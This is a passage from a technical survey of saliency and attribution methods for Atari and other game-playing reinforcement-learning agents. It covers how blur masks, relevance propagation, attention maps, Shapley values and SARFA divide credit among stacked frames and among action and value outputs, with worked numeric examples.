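where t is the current step. The agent's memory therefore still held whatever it had gathered from the unblurred past. If the memory already contained the ball's course, blurring the ball in the current frame might change little, and the ball would look unimportant. The researchers acknowledge the problem and give an agent that has learned about the ball's velocity as their example.

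Applying the method to a four-frame stack therefore requires a decision that the original formula does not settle. One option is to blur only the newest image. That leaves three sharp images of the ball, from which the network might work out where it should be now. Another is to blur the same position in all four images, but the mask then affects each appearance of the ball differently. In the falling-ball example, successive positions are exactly five pixels apart. If the mask reaches 1 at its centre and sits on the ball's newest position, its strength at each appearance is as follows:

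| Image | Distance from the centre of the mask | Strength of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 pixels | 100% |
| Third | 5 pixels | 61% |
| Second | 10 pixels | 14% |
| Oldest | 15 pixels | 1% |

The resulting score mixes a strong change to the newest image with weaker changes to the older ones. If the ball moved faster, the blur would barely affect it in the older images, while a stationary object would be blurred equally in all four. Two objects could therefore get different scores purely because they move at different speeds.

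SARFA, a later method, can use the same blur but scores its effect on the chosen action.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes the output and shares it out among the pixels. It works backwards from the output. Each neuron j that has received some relevance Rⱼ passes it down to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cₖⱼ) Rⱼ

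Here cᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and k runs over all the inputs to j. The fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. If the Q-value is 0.6, the pixel scores add up to 0.6. LRP divides up the output, unlike a gradient, which measures how the output would change. It needs one forward and one backward pass, and access to the network's weights and activations.

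The formula doesn't specify how to measure a contribution. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to DQN agents that played Breakout and Video Pinball. In most of the network, it counted only positive contributions, so that cᵢⱼ = max(0, xᵢwᵢⱼ), where xᵢ is the activation of input neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive relevances of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

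This rule fails at the lowest layer because black pixels have a brightness of zero, so the background would receive no relevance. For that layer, the researchers therefore used cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ², which does not depend on brightness.

The switch affects how relevance is divided between stacked frames, because the lowest layer is also where the four images are combined. Suppose a filter has one weight of 0.9 on the newest image, one of 0.3 on the oldest, and zeros elsewhere. The squares are 0.81 and 0.09, so the newest image receives 90% of the filter's relevance and the oldest receives 10%, whatever the two images contain. The overall division between frames can still vary, since different filters are active at different moments. But Such and colleagues found that DQN's first-layer weights tend to be smaller on older images. Squaring the weights exaggerates this difference, so a low score for an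 old frame may partly reflect the rule.

LRP produces a score for every pixel in every frame, or 4 × 84 × 84 scores in total. Lapuschkin and colleagues then add the four scores at each position to make a single heat map, divide by the largest absolute value, and enlarge the map to the original 210 × 160 screen size. Adding the scores removes the time axis, and dividing them means that two maps can look equally bright even if LRP distributed a much larger Q-value across one of them.

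### Built-in attention

All the methods so far explain a network after training. An attention-based agent produces maps as it runs, so they need no extra passes. But attention has to be part of the agent's design before training, so these maps cannot explain an existing DQN.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, wanted maps that were easier to interpret than those from perturbations, which cannot reveal decisions based on something missing from the frame. Their agent receives one colour frame per step. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn it into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with two lists of numbers, a key K and a value V. A second recurrent network produces four lists of numbers called queries, using only what it remembers from the previous step. For each query q, the attention weight of cell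 (i, j) is

A(i, j) = exp(q · K(i, j)) / Σ exp(q · K(i′, j′)),

where the sum runs over all the cells. A cell gets a large weight if its key matches the query, and the weights add up to 1. The network then calculates the weighted sum of the values, Σ A(i, j)V(i, j), and passes it on to the layers that choose the action. The map shows the weights A over the current frame, with one map per query.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, made a smaller change to the standard DQN layers by inserting an attention module after the last convolutional layer. The module gives each cell of that layer's output a positive weight, and the weights do not have to add up to 1. To draw the map, they light up the whole patch of the input that each cell depends on, with a brightness proportional to the cell's weight. In the standard network each patch is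 36 by 36 pixels, or 18% of the image, so the maps are blurry. A second design with smaller patches gave much sharper maps but lower game scores. In both designs, the module comes after the layer that merges the input frames, so all the frames share one map.

Methods for turning attention weights into pictures vary widely. Nikulin and colleagues surveyed nine earlier attention-based agents and listed five methods, including simple enlargement, gradients and Grad-CAM. They found two papers vague about the procedure.

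An attention weight does not by itself measure influence, because the network multiplies it by a value before using it. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The first contributes 0.09 to the sum and the second contributes 0.5, although the first looks nine times brighter on the map. Later layers may also ignore part of the sum or use it for only one of the outputs, which the attention weights alone cannot show. When Mott and colleagues applied the blur method to their own agent in Ms. Pac-Man, the policy changed mainly when they blurred the area covered by one query's map, and the value estimate changed mainly when they blurred the area covered by another's.

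In this agent, a bright cell also represents both the pixels beneath it and information from earlier frames, because the recurrent layer mixes the two before the attention weights apply. A bright spot on the ball could therefore mean that the network is using the ball's current position, its past path or both.

Mott and colleagues offer some evidence that the maps are informative. They set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agent play four games, and its scores did not fall. The agent therefore does not need the dark areas of its maps to play as well, at least in those games, but the test does not show which of the bright areas determined an action.

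### Frames and outputs compared

The table describes each method as the named researchers applied it to agents.

| Method | What it alters or differentiates | Frames covered | Output measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, Wang and colleagues | Derivatives with respect to every input pixel | All, with a separate map for each | State value, or the best action's advantage |
| Jacobian, Zahavy and colleagues | Derivatives with respect to every input pixel | All, but the merging rule is unclear | The DQN's value prediction |
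| Grad-CAM, Weitkamp and colleagues | Derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer | One map for the whole input; number of frames unclear | Chosen action's logit |
| Occlusion, Huber and colleagues | Black square | Not stated, probably all four | Chosen action's Q-value |
| RISE, Huber and colleagues | Random soft-edged masks | Not stated, probably all four | Chosen action's Q-value |
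| LIME, Huber and colleagues | Random sets of blacked-out superpixels | Not stated, probably all four | Chosen action's Q-value |
| Object masking, Iyer and colleagues | Object painted in the background colour | Finds objects in the newest; frames painted over not stated | Chosen action's Q-value |
| Gaussian blur, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* | Small blurred area | Current frame only; memory unaltered | All logits, or the critic's value |
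| LRP, Lapuschkin and colleagues | Nothing; divides up the output | All four, then added together | Largest Q-value |
| Attention, Mott and colleagues | Nothing; displays internal weights | Current frame, mixed with memory of earlier ones | None |
| Attention, Nikulin and colleagues | Nothing; displays internal weights | All input frames, in one map | None |

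## How should credit be divided among the frames of a stack?

The ball in Pong usually appears in all four images of a stack. If the agent moves its paddle up because of the ball, the credit in a heat map might go to one appearance or be spread over all four. The result depends on how the researcher treats the frames, and the common methods measure different things.

| Treatment of the frames | What the score for a location measures |
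|---|---|
| A separate map for each frame | The effect of that location in that frame |
| Signed sum of the four maps | The net effect across the stack, so opposite effects cancel |
| Sum of the absolute values | The total size of the effects, whatever their direction |
| A mask on one frame | The change in the output when the location disappears from one frame and stays in the other three |
| The same mask on all frames | The change in the output when the location disappears from the whole stack |

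For gradients, the signed sum, Σₜ ∂f/∂xₜ(u), is the rate at which the output f changes when pixel u gets slightly brighter in all four frames at once. The absolute sum is the fastest rate possible if the pixel may brighten in some frames and darken in others. The two sums agree for a network that averages the four frames but differ for the subtracting filter in the previous section. That filter responds to a sudden change in brightness but not to a lasting one, so its signed map is blank.

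Which frames to mask depends on what the researcher wants to know. The maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* are meant to identify the key information in the current frame, so masking that frame alone makes sense. Someone who wants to know whether the agent needs the ball at all would have to remove it from every frame in the stack.

### When both frames are necessary

A motion detector like the filter described earlier might output 1 if a certain pixel is lit in one frame and its right-hand neighbour is lit in the next, and 0 otherwise. When a ball crosses the two pixels, the output is 1. Masking either frame alone reduces it to 0, so each frame gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output was 1. Each score correctly shows that the detector needs that frame, but the scores cannot be shares of the credit, because each includes the whole joint effect.

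Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, adapted them to the frames of a video, to explain networks that recognise actions such as plugging in a cable. The frames are the players in a cooperative game, and the network's output is the reward they earn together. Begin with every frame masked, restore the frames one at a time, and credit each frame with the change in output when it returns. A frame's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

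φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of frames, S runs over every set of frames that excludes frame i, |S| is the number of frames in S, and v(S) is the output when only the frames in S are visible.

The motion detector has two relevant frames, which can return in two orders. In either order, the first frame to return adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each frame therefore adds one half on average, and the two halves add up to the output of 1.

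Price and Damen call this division fair because it is the only one that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for an empty one. Two frames that always add the same amount must receive equal shares. If a frame always adds at least as much to the score of one label as to the score of another, its share for the first label must be at least as large. A division that is fair in this sense doesn't show where the information is. Two frames that together show a motion can receive equal shares, though neither contains half of the motion.

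The exact calculation requires one run of the network for every possible set of visible frames, so a stack of four needs only 2⁴ = 16 runs. Price and Damen report that a video of 49 frames would need about 10¹⁴ runs, which they cut to 49,000 by sampling.

They also compared Shapley values with Grad-CAM and with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. For a network that combines separate scores for each frame, the three methods largely agreed, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.89. For a network that learns relations between frames, the correlations between Shapley values and the other two methods were only 0.56 and 0.60. A DQN mixes its frames in the first layer, so it is probably more like the second network, and the choice of method is likely to matter for it too.

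### When any frame would do

Now suppose a detector outputs 1 if a stationary object is visible in any of the four frames, and 0 otherwise. Masking any one frame leaves the output at 1, because the object is still visible in the other three, so each frame scores 0. Masking the object in every frame reduces the output to 0, so the object as a whole scores 1. In the Shapley calculation, the first frame restored adds 1 and the rest add nothing. Each frame comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each receives one quarter of the credit.

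In Atari games, walls, score displays and motionless paddles appear in the same place in every frame of the stack. A researcher who masks only the newest frame could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the opponent's paddle, when the network is still getting the paddle's position from the older frames.

Comparing the scores from masking each frame separately with the score from masking all frames together helps to detect the problem. For the motion detector, the single-frame scores add up to 2, and masking both frames scores 1. For the stationary object, the single-frame scores add up to 0, and masking all frames scores 1. A total above the joint score suggests that the network needs the frames together, and a total below it suggests that the frames can replace one another. Shapley values add up to 1 in both examples, so they do not show this difference.

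Interchangeable frames also make Shapley values harder to interpret in long videos. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word as a player and masked frames by setting their pixels to zero. Single frames had smaller values than single words, especially in the models that took in the most frames. Pollard and Wray suggest that the models make too little use of video. But if any one of 180 frames were enough to answer a question, each would receive only 1/180 of the credit, however much the model relied on the video. The combined contribution of all the frames avoids this problem, and it is better evidence for their conclusion because it was consistently low in five of the models and strong only in VideoLLaMA3.

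*MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) groups interchangeable frames, then calculates a Shapley value for each group. It merges neighbouring frames as long as replacing the whole group with one of them, the keyframe, barely changes the network's output. At the same merging threshold, videos of everyday activities shrank to about 4.5 keyframes on average and kept their predicted label 98% of the time, compared with about 6.4 keyframes and 91% for videos from a dataset that depends more on motion.

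Wijayasingha then removed the groups from the motion-heavy videos, highest-scoring first, and tracked the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 0.34 with group scores, 0.38 with Shapley values for single frames, and 0.46 with a random order. A smaller area is better because removing important frames should lower confidence quickly. However, the test removes whole groups, which favors group scores.

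Grouping frames makes sense when they repeat one another. In a Pong stack, replacing the four images with copies of one would remove the ball's motion. If the agent uses the ball's velocity, its output should change, so the method would keep the images separate.

### How the baseline changes the shares

A third example shows how much the division of credit depends on the baseline, the input that stands for missing information. Suppose a network has already located the ball at x = 40 in one frame and x = 44 in the next, and outputs the velocity, 44 − 40 = 4. The gradient is +1 for the newer position and −1 for the older one, so the gradients sum to 0, although the output is 4.

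To calculate Shapley values, a researcher has to replace each masked position with a number, called the baseline. If both frames use the same baseline, masking both gives a velocity of 0, so the two shares must add up to 4. How the 4 is split between the frames depends on the baseline.

| Baseline for both frames | Output with only the older frame visible | Output with only the newer frame visible | Older frame's share | Newer frame's share |
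|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 − 40 = 2 | 44 − 42 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 44 | 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 − 44 = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 − 40 = −40 | 44 − 0 = 44 | −40 | 44 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same network and the same input. A baseline of 44 compares the moving ball with a ball at rest in its present position. The two cases differ only in where the ball was before, so the older frame receives all the credit. A baseline of 42 compares the moving ball with a ball at rest halfway between its two positions. A baseline of 0 puts the resting ball at the left edge of the screen, and the large shares of opposite sign mostly reflect the moving ball's distance from that edge.

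The comparison of masks described above also fails when the network subtracts one frame from the other. With a baseline of 42, masking either frame alone lowers the output by 2, and masking both lowers it by 4. The single-frame scores add up to the joint score, so the comparison gives no sign that the network combines the frames, even though the velocity exists only as a difference between them.

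With real frames, a researcher has to decide what to put in place of a missing image. Price and Damen warn that this choice has a large effect on the scores. They avoid it by building a set of networks for sequences of up to eight frames, so they can remove a frame without replacing it. Wijayasingha objects that the scores then explain this new set of networks and not the original network. The same objection would apply to an Atari agent, because its first layer always takes four images, and versions trained on fewer would be different agents.

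Wijayasingha's own method replaces removed frames with copies of a neighbouring frame. To compare this with using black frames, he removed one group of frames from each video and measured how far the network's internal representation shifted, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. On the everyday activities, the shift was about 0.04 with repeated frames and 0.09 with black ones. On the motion-heavy videos, it was 0.013 to 0.014 with repeated frames and 0.018 with black ones.

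Repetition is not a better baseline just because it causes a smaller shift. A repeated neighbour may disturb the network less because it still supplies much of the information that the experimenter meant to remove. For this reason, Wijayasingha rejects interpolating the missing frame from those on either side. In a game, repeating a frame also adds false information, because the ball appears to stop. Replacing the second-newest image with the newest gives the baseline of 44 in the table. Such a stack may also be impossible in the game.

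*TempShap* (2026), a study of forecasting models, raises another choice about how to fill in missing values. Interventional Shapley values ignore what is still visible when filling them in, while conditional Shapley values use whatever is likely given the visible part. Suppose a network checks only the newer of two frames for a stationary object that is present in half of all stacks. The conditional method can fill in the newer frame correctly from the older one, so it gives each frame a quarter of a point. The interventional method gives the newer frame half a point and the older one nothing. Researchers describe conditional values as "true to the data" and interventional values as "true to the model". Interventional values are better for explaining what an agent's network computes, because they give no credit to a frame that the network ignores.

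### Why moving objects leave several marks

Laying all four maps over one picture creates a further problem, because a still object's marks land on top of one another while a moving object's marks spread out along its path. The falling ball from the earlier example would leave marks at (40, 30), (44, 33), (48, 36) and (52, 39). If the picture is the newest image, it shows the ball only at (52, 39), so the other three marks seem to highlight empty background.

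The spread also affects brightness. Suppose the ball and a motionless paddle each receive a score of 0.25 in each of four frames. Adding the four maps gives the paddle one mark of 1 and the ball four marks of 0.25. The paddle looks four times as bright as the ball, although their totals are equal.

The pooled heat maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues have this problem, although their positive-only rule prevents values from different frames from cancelling out, as gradients can. In one figure, they coloured each frame of the stacked input differently, from red for the oldest to magenta for the newest, and left unchanging pixels grey. Colouring the heat map the same way would let readers tell the ball's four marks apart.

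A small mask applied at the same coordinates in every frame hides the motionless paddle in all four frames but the moving ball in only one. If the agent needs to see the ball only once, masking any one of its four positions will score 0, and the ball will be missing from the map. If the agent relies on a motion detector, masks at two of the positions might each receive the full score, and the map would then exaggerate the ball's importance.

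A researcher can avoid this by following the object from frame to frame. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, labelled the objects in all four frames of 150 Pong inputs and averaged the relevance over each object's pixels. The ball's score then covers its pixels in all four frames, even when its position changes.

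A follow-up study by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar method to four Atari games but summed the relevance over each object's pixels instead of averaging it, which favours large objects. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in trained DQN agents and about 20% in two kinds of actor-critic agent. This difference between agents is more informative than a comparison between the bricks and the tiny ball would be, because the bricks are the same size for every agent.

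Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with other methods, including local blurring, and found the same broad patterns. But according to their formula, the blur alters only the newest frame, while the relevance scores cover all four, so the agreement supports their conclusions about which objects matter but not about which frames matter. They acknowledge that object labels may hide relations such as distances and velocities. A ball's total score could be the same whether the network used its position or its movement.

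### Chen and Yi's frame-by-frame maps

Chen and Yi (2017), in *The Game Imitation*, kept the frames separate in their maps and in most of their network. They trained the network on about 600,000 frames of recorded play from Super Smash Bros., a fighting game for the Nintendo 64, to predict which of 30 button commands a human player was pressing. The network received four colour images, each a sixth of a second apart, so the stack spanned half a second.

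Chen and Yi compared two ways of merging the four frames. In early merging, which DQN uses, the first layer combines all four. They objected that the later layers then have no direct access to the separate time points. In late merging, each frame passes through its own convolutional layers, with separate weights, and the network combines the outputs only in the fully connected layers. After one pass through the training data, the late-merging network was about 1% more accurate than both the early-merging network and one that received a single frame.

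For the late-merging network, Chen and Yi calculated the gradient of the predicted command's score with respect to the pixels of each frame. The older frames had stronger gradients when the player's character was flying away and its trajectory mattered, while the newer frames had stronger gradients when danger was close and the player had to react quickly. In one example, the gradients highlighted the player's character, Pikachu, in the newer frames and its opponent, Mario, in the older ones. Chen and Yi concluded that the network was extracting useful information from the characters' trajectories.

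A single pooled map would not have shown any of this. Because the pattern changes between situations, it also can't be explained by one stream's weights always giving it larger gradients. But the researchers selected only a few examples and interpreted them by eye. They did not count how often the pattern occurred, or test the effect of removing or reordering frames. The small gain in accuracy over the single-image network suggests that the older frames added little to most predictions, although Chen and Yi thought that the late-merging network played in a richer way.

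This network learned by imitation, so the copycat shortcut could also produce strong gradients on the older frames, even if the network doesn't calculate velocity. Maps for an Atari agent trained by reward might look different.

### Policies with longer histories

The same question arises in recent research on robots, but over much longer histories. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) covers policies that follow written instructions and may need evidence from earlier views. Its method makes a map for each past and present view, estimates which stage of the instructions each map relates to, and gives more weight to past views that match the current stage. According to the paper, its account of past and present evidence describes the scope of the explanation, not the policy's internal computation. The weights come from the explanation method, so they do not measure how much the policy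 used each view.

*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) tests a robot policy's use of its past more directly by masking one completed pick-and-place action in the visual history. The number of actions that the policy inferred then fell by exactly one. Removing only one frame from the middle of the action might have left enough evidence for the policy to count it anyway. If each event always adds one to the count, masking events one at a time and computing Shapley values both give each event a credit of one.

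The closest equivalent in Pong would be to mask the ball at its position in each of the four frames, trying every combination of frames. This would take only 16 runs of the network per decision, but none of these studies from 2025 and 2026 does it for a game-playing agent.

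## Does the map explain the chosen action, the value of the situation, or every action at once?

Dividing credit among frames presupposes some number to divide, and an agent's network produces several. An action's Q-value is the state value plus the action's advantage, so when a researcher covers part of the screen, the Q-value changes by

ΔQ(s, a) = ΔV(s) + ΔA(s, a).

A region can score highly because it shows that the game is going well or badly, even if it doesn't help the agent choose between actions.

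### The score on the screen

The displayed score is the standard example. It often shows how far a game has progressed, and so how much reward remains. If covering the score lowers every action's Q-value by the same amount, the agent still chooses the same action by the same margin, but a map of that action's Q-value will highlight the score.

Wang and colleagues' value and advantage maps for their dueling network show the difference. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little while the road was clear and steering hardly mattered, but it highlighted a car immediately in front. These maps come from only two selected moments. Huber and colleagues noticed a similar difference across several methods for DQN agents. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the score, while maps from every other method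 regularly did.

The score can affect the choice of action too. In Amidar, a maze game, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found that the score was often as salient as the player's character. When the researchers replaced the displayed score with random values, or reset it to zero every few steps, the agent collected less reward. One of their hypotheses was that the agent used the score to look up its next move in a memorised route. Attributing a highlighted score to state value alone therefore requires checking which output the score changes.

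Actor-critic networks make this check easier because they have separate outputs for the action and the value. In the Breakout agent of *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the fully trained actor's map emphasised the ball and paddle, while the critic's emphasised the upper left corner of the wall. *TDHook* (2025), which presents an interpretability library, computes two gradient maps for a chess network, one for the logit of the best legal move and one for the probability of winning. In the second map, the attacking pieces had positive scores and the black king had a negative one.

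A critic's map explains the critic's estimate of future reward, not the reward the agent actually gets. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. Covering the ball in Pong might barely change the critic's estimate, even though an agent that could not see the ball would soon lose points. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), points out that Shapley values for a value function assume that the agent will still see everything when it acts. Measuring the effect on outcomes requires hiding the information from the policy. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of this measurement that hides the information in one state, lets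 the agent act normally everywhere else, and compares the expected returns.

### Separating value from advantage in a DQN

An ordinary DQN outputs only Q-values, which do not determine a unique state value V and set of advantages. As Wang and colleagues explain, adding a constant to V and subtracting it from every advantage leaves all the Q-values unchanged. A researcher therefore has to choose a reference point. For the Breakout example with Q-values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, three reasonable choices give different answers.

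| Definition of the state value | State value | Advantage of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Q-value | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average weighted by the policy's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Plain average of the Q-values | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If advantage is measured from the largest Q-value, the chosen action's advantage is always zero, so its gradient map is blank. Perturbing the input changes that advantage only if another action's Q-value rises above the chosen action's. Wang and colleagues measure advantage from the average Q-value instead, because this makes training more stable. Their value map therefore shows what affects the average Q-value across all actions, including those the agent would never take.

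### How different scores register the same change

Suppose a network gives the actions left, stay and right scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent goes left. The scores could be Q-values or logits. The table shows how three scoring rules respond when a perturbation changes these scores.

| Effect of the perturbation | New scores | Drop in the chosen action's score | Half the squared change in all scores | SARFA |
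|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fall by 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only left falls by 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Only right rises by 3 | (2, 1, 3) | 0 | 4.5 | 0.48 |

Iyer and colleagues used the drop in the chosen action's score for their object maps. This drop is 1 in both of the first two rows, so it cannot distinguish a worse situation from a weaker case for going left. It also doesn't show that the agent would switch from left to right in the last row.

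The squared-difference score from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* detects that switch, but if the numbers are logits, it also counts changes that don't affect the policy. Lowering all three logits by 1 leaves the policy unchanged but scores 1.5, three times as high as lowering only left by 1. Part of an actor map may therefore show logit shifts that have no effect on behaviour. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring would remove this part. Lowering all three would then score 0, and lowering only left would score 0.33.

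The table omits the critic's value, which can change while all the logits stay the same. The reverse is also possible.

### SARFA step by step

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to highlight only what matters to the chosen action. Their opening example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a black rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the expected reward of every move, although that queen plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but does not affect the expected reward of the chosen one. Puri and colleagues argue that a map of the chosen move should highlight neither piece.

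The method scores a perturbation that changes the input from s to s′, where â is the action that the agent chose for s.

1. Turn the Q-values into relative scores with a softmax: P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over all actions. For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, left gets 0.665.
2. Calculate the drop in the chosen action's relative score, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If all the Q-values fall equally, Δp is 0. If only left falls by 1, its relative score drops to 0.422, so Δp is 0.243.
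3. Set the chosen action aside and apply a softmax to the others. In the example, stay gets 0.731 and right gets 0.269. Call these relative scores R(s, a).
4. Measure how much the perturbation changes them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence: D = Σ R(s′, a) ln[R(s′, a) / R(s, a)]. This is 0 if the other actions keep the same standing relative to one another.
5. Convert the divergence into a similarity, K = 1 / (1 + D), which is 1 if nothing has changed among the other actions and approaches 0 as the divergence grows.
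6. Combine the two quantities with a harmonic mean: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

When only left falls, D is 0 and K is 1, so S = 2 × 0.243 / 1.243 = 0.39. When all three fall, Δp is 0, so S is also 0. Puri and colleagues chose the harmonic mean of K and Δp because it is low whenever either is low.

The appendix to Huber and colleagues' benchmark defines K as the divergence itself. By that formula, a perturbation that lowered only the chosen action's value would have K = 0 and score 0, although SARFA should score such a change highly. This may be a slip in the description that is not in the researchers' code.

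In its original form, K often makes little difference. If Δp is 0.1, the score is 0.18 when the other actions are undisturbed and 0.17 when the divergence is 1, which is a large disturbance. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, which is usually Δp. SARFA therefore filters out changes in state value well, but it only mildly discounts features that affect the other actions.

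Puri and colleagues also say that scores lie between 0 and 1, which requires Δp to be positive. If covering an object makes the chosen action more attractive, the formula gives a negative number. A map restricted to positive scores leaves out objects that made the action less attractive.

### What the softmax assumes about rewards

Step 1 treats Q-values as logits. But Q-values are in units of reward, and whoever trains the agent chooses those units. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the true Q-values by ten and leaves the best action unchanged, but it changes SARFA's scores. In the example where left's Q-value falls to equal stay's, the score is 0.39. If all the Q-values were ten times smaller, it would be 0.04, and if ten times larger, it would be 0.67.

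In real agents, Q-values can vary widely between states and differ little between actions. Huber and colleagues scaled rewards so that the smallest was 1, rather than reducing each to its sign, and their Pac-Man agent had Q-values of around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best actions, while the average state value was about 15. A softmax over two actions with that gap gives 0.51 and 0.49. An object responsible for the entire gap would get a SARFA score of only 0.02, although erasing it would leave the agent with no reason to prefer its chosen action.

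Dividing the Q-values by a typical gap before applying the softmax would help, but the researcher would have to choose the gap. The problem largely disappears with logits, because their softmax gives the agent's actual action probabilities. Puri and colleagues write that they needed only a Q-value function, but their Atari agents were actor-critic networks, which do not output Q-values. They presumably used the logits, in which case Δp was the drop in the probability of the chosen action.

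### Why left and not right?

People often want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most contrastive explanations of agents compare the outcomes of two actions. One such explanation might be that going left leads to a point and going right leads to a lost life, which doesn't identify anything on the screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats expected outcomes and important input features as two separate ways to explain an action.

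A saliency map can be contrastive if it explains a difference between two outputs. For actions a and b, the score of a perturbation is

C = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] − [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, b)].

The state value cancels out, so there is no need to choose a reference point. The same formula works for logits, where the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. A shift shared by all logits also cancels out.

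Suppose that going right has a score of 0 in the last row of the earlier table because there is an enemy on the right, and that erasing the enemy raises this score to 3. The contrastive score is then 3 for left against right and 0 for left against stay. The enemy therefore explains why the agent did not go right, but not why it moved instead of staying put. A single map for "left" would merge these two results.

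Puri and colleagues' argument for SARFA implies that the enemy in this example should get a low score, because it affects only an action that the agent rejected, as the black pawn does in the chess position. But the enemy is the correct answer to the question of why the agent did not go right. SARFA still gives it 0.48, compared with 0.59 if K were 1, so the formula supports contrastive explanations better than the argument behind it does.

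An action's advantage is an average of such contrasts. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a paper on attribution for language models, shows that the advantage equals the action's expected gain over a reference action drawn at random from the policy. In the Breakout example, left is worth 0.1 more than stay and 0.5 more than right, and the policy chooses stay and right with probabilities 0.24 and 0.09. The advantage of left is therefore 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.07. Because of this weighting, a map of the advantage mostly reflects the contrast with actions the agent was likely to take.

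In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) train a second network, VisionMask, to draw a separate map for every action. The training procedure keeps the pixels that a map highlights, replaces the rest with background, and feeds the result to the agent. It rewards VisionMask if the agent takes the chosen action when given that action's map but not when given the other actions' maps. It also rewards maps that cover a small area and leave out nothing useful. In one example from Super Mario Bros., the agent moved left and the map highlighted a piranha plant. When the researchers erased the plant, the agent jumped right instead.

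That experiment gives direct evidence about a contrast, at least for one frame. The maps for rejected actions are harder to interpret, because training encourages them to lead the agent away from the chosen action, but not necessarily towards the action they are supposed to explain. Zuo and colleagues allow them to be empty. A map labelled "right" may therefore show little about what would have made the agent go right.

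### When the choice hardly matters

Zuo and colleagues point out that a well-trained image classifier usually gives the wrong labels scores close to zero, while an agent may give a rejected action almost the same probability as the chosen one. When the ball in Breakout has just bounced upwards, for example, the paddle has plenty of time to move either way. Rescaling the scores can still make a map of such a decision look as vivid as any other. Wang and colleagues warn that when Q-values are this close, a little noise in training can reorder the actions and make a greedy agent switch abruptly. An explanation of why the agent chose left over right may then reflect little more than noise. Reporting the gap between the top two actions beside each map would alert readers to these cases.

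Two actions can have the same value without being equally probable. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a junction where both roads to its destination are equally long. A sign points right, and the car always follows signs. If it could not see the direction on the sign, it would turn at random, so the probability of turning right would fall from 1 to 0.5. The direction therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.5 for the car's behaviour, but no credit for the distance travelled, which is the same either way. A behaviour map would highlight the sign and an outcome map would not, and both would be correct.

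### Actions drawn at random

SARFA assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, but an actor-critic agent usually samples its action from a probability distribution. If the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it doesn't take the most probable action a third of the time, or about five times a second at fifteen decisions a second.

If the agent stays put, the screen can explain why that action had a probability of 0.24, but not why the random draw selected it. Beechey and colleagues therefore attribute the probability of each action separately. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, each feature's contributions add up to 0 across all the actions. In the junction example, the sign contributes +0.5 to the probability of turning right and −0.5 to the probability of turning left.

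Random exploration and sticky actions also produce button presses that the visual input doesn't explain. Researchers who make maps from recorded play should therefore save the network's outputs as well as the button presses.

### Policies with many actions

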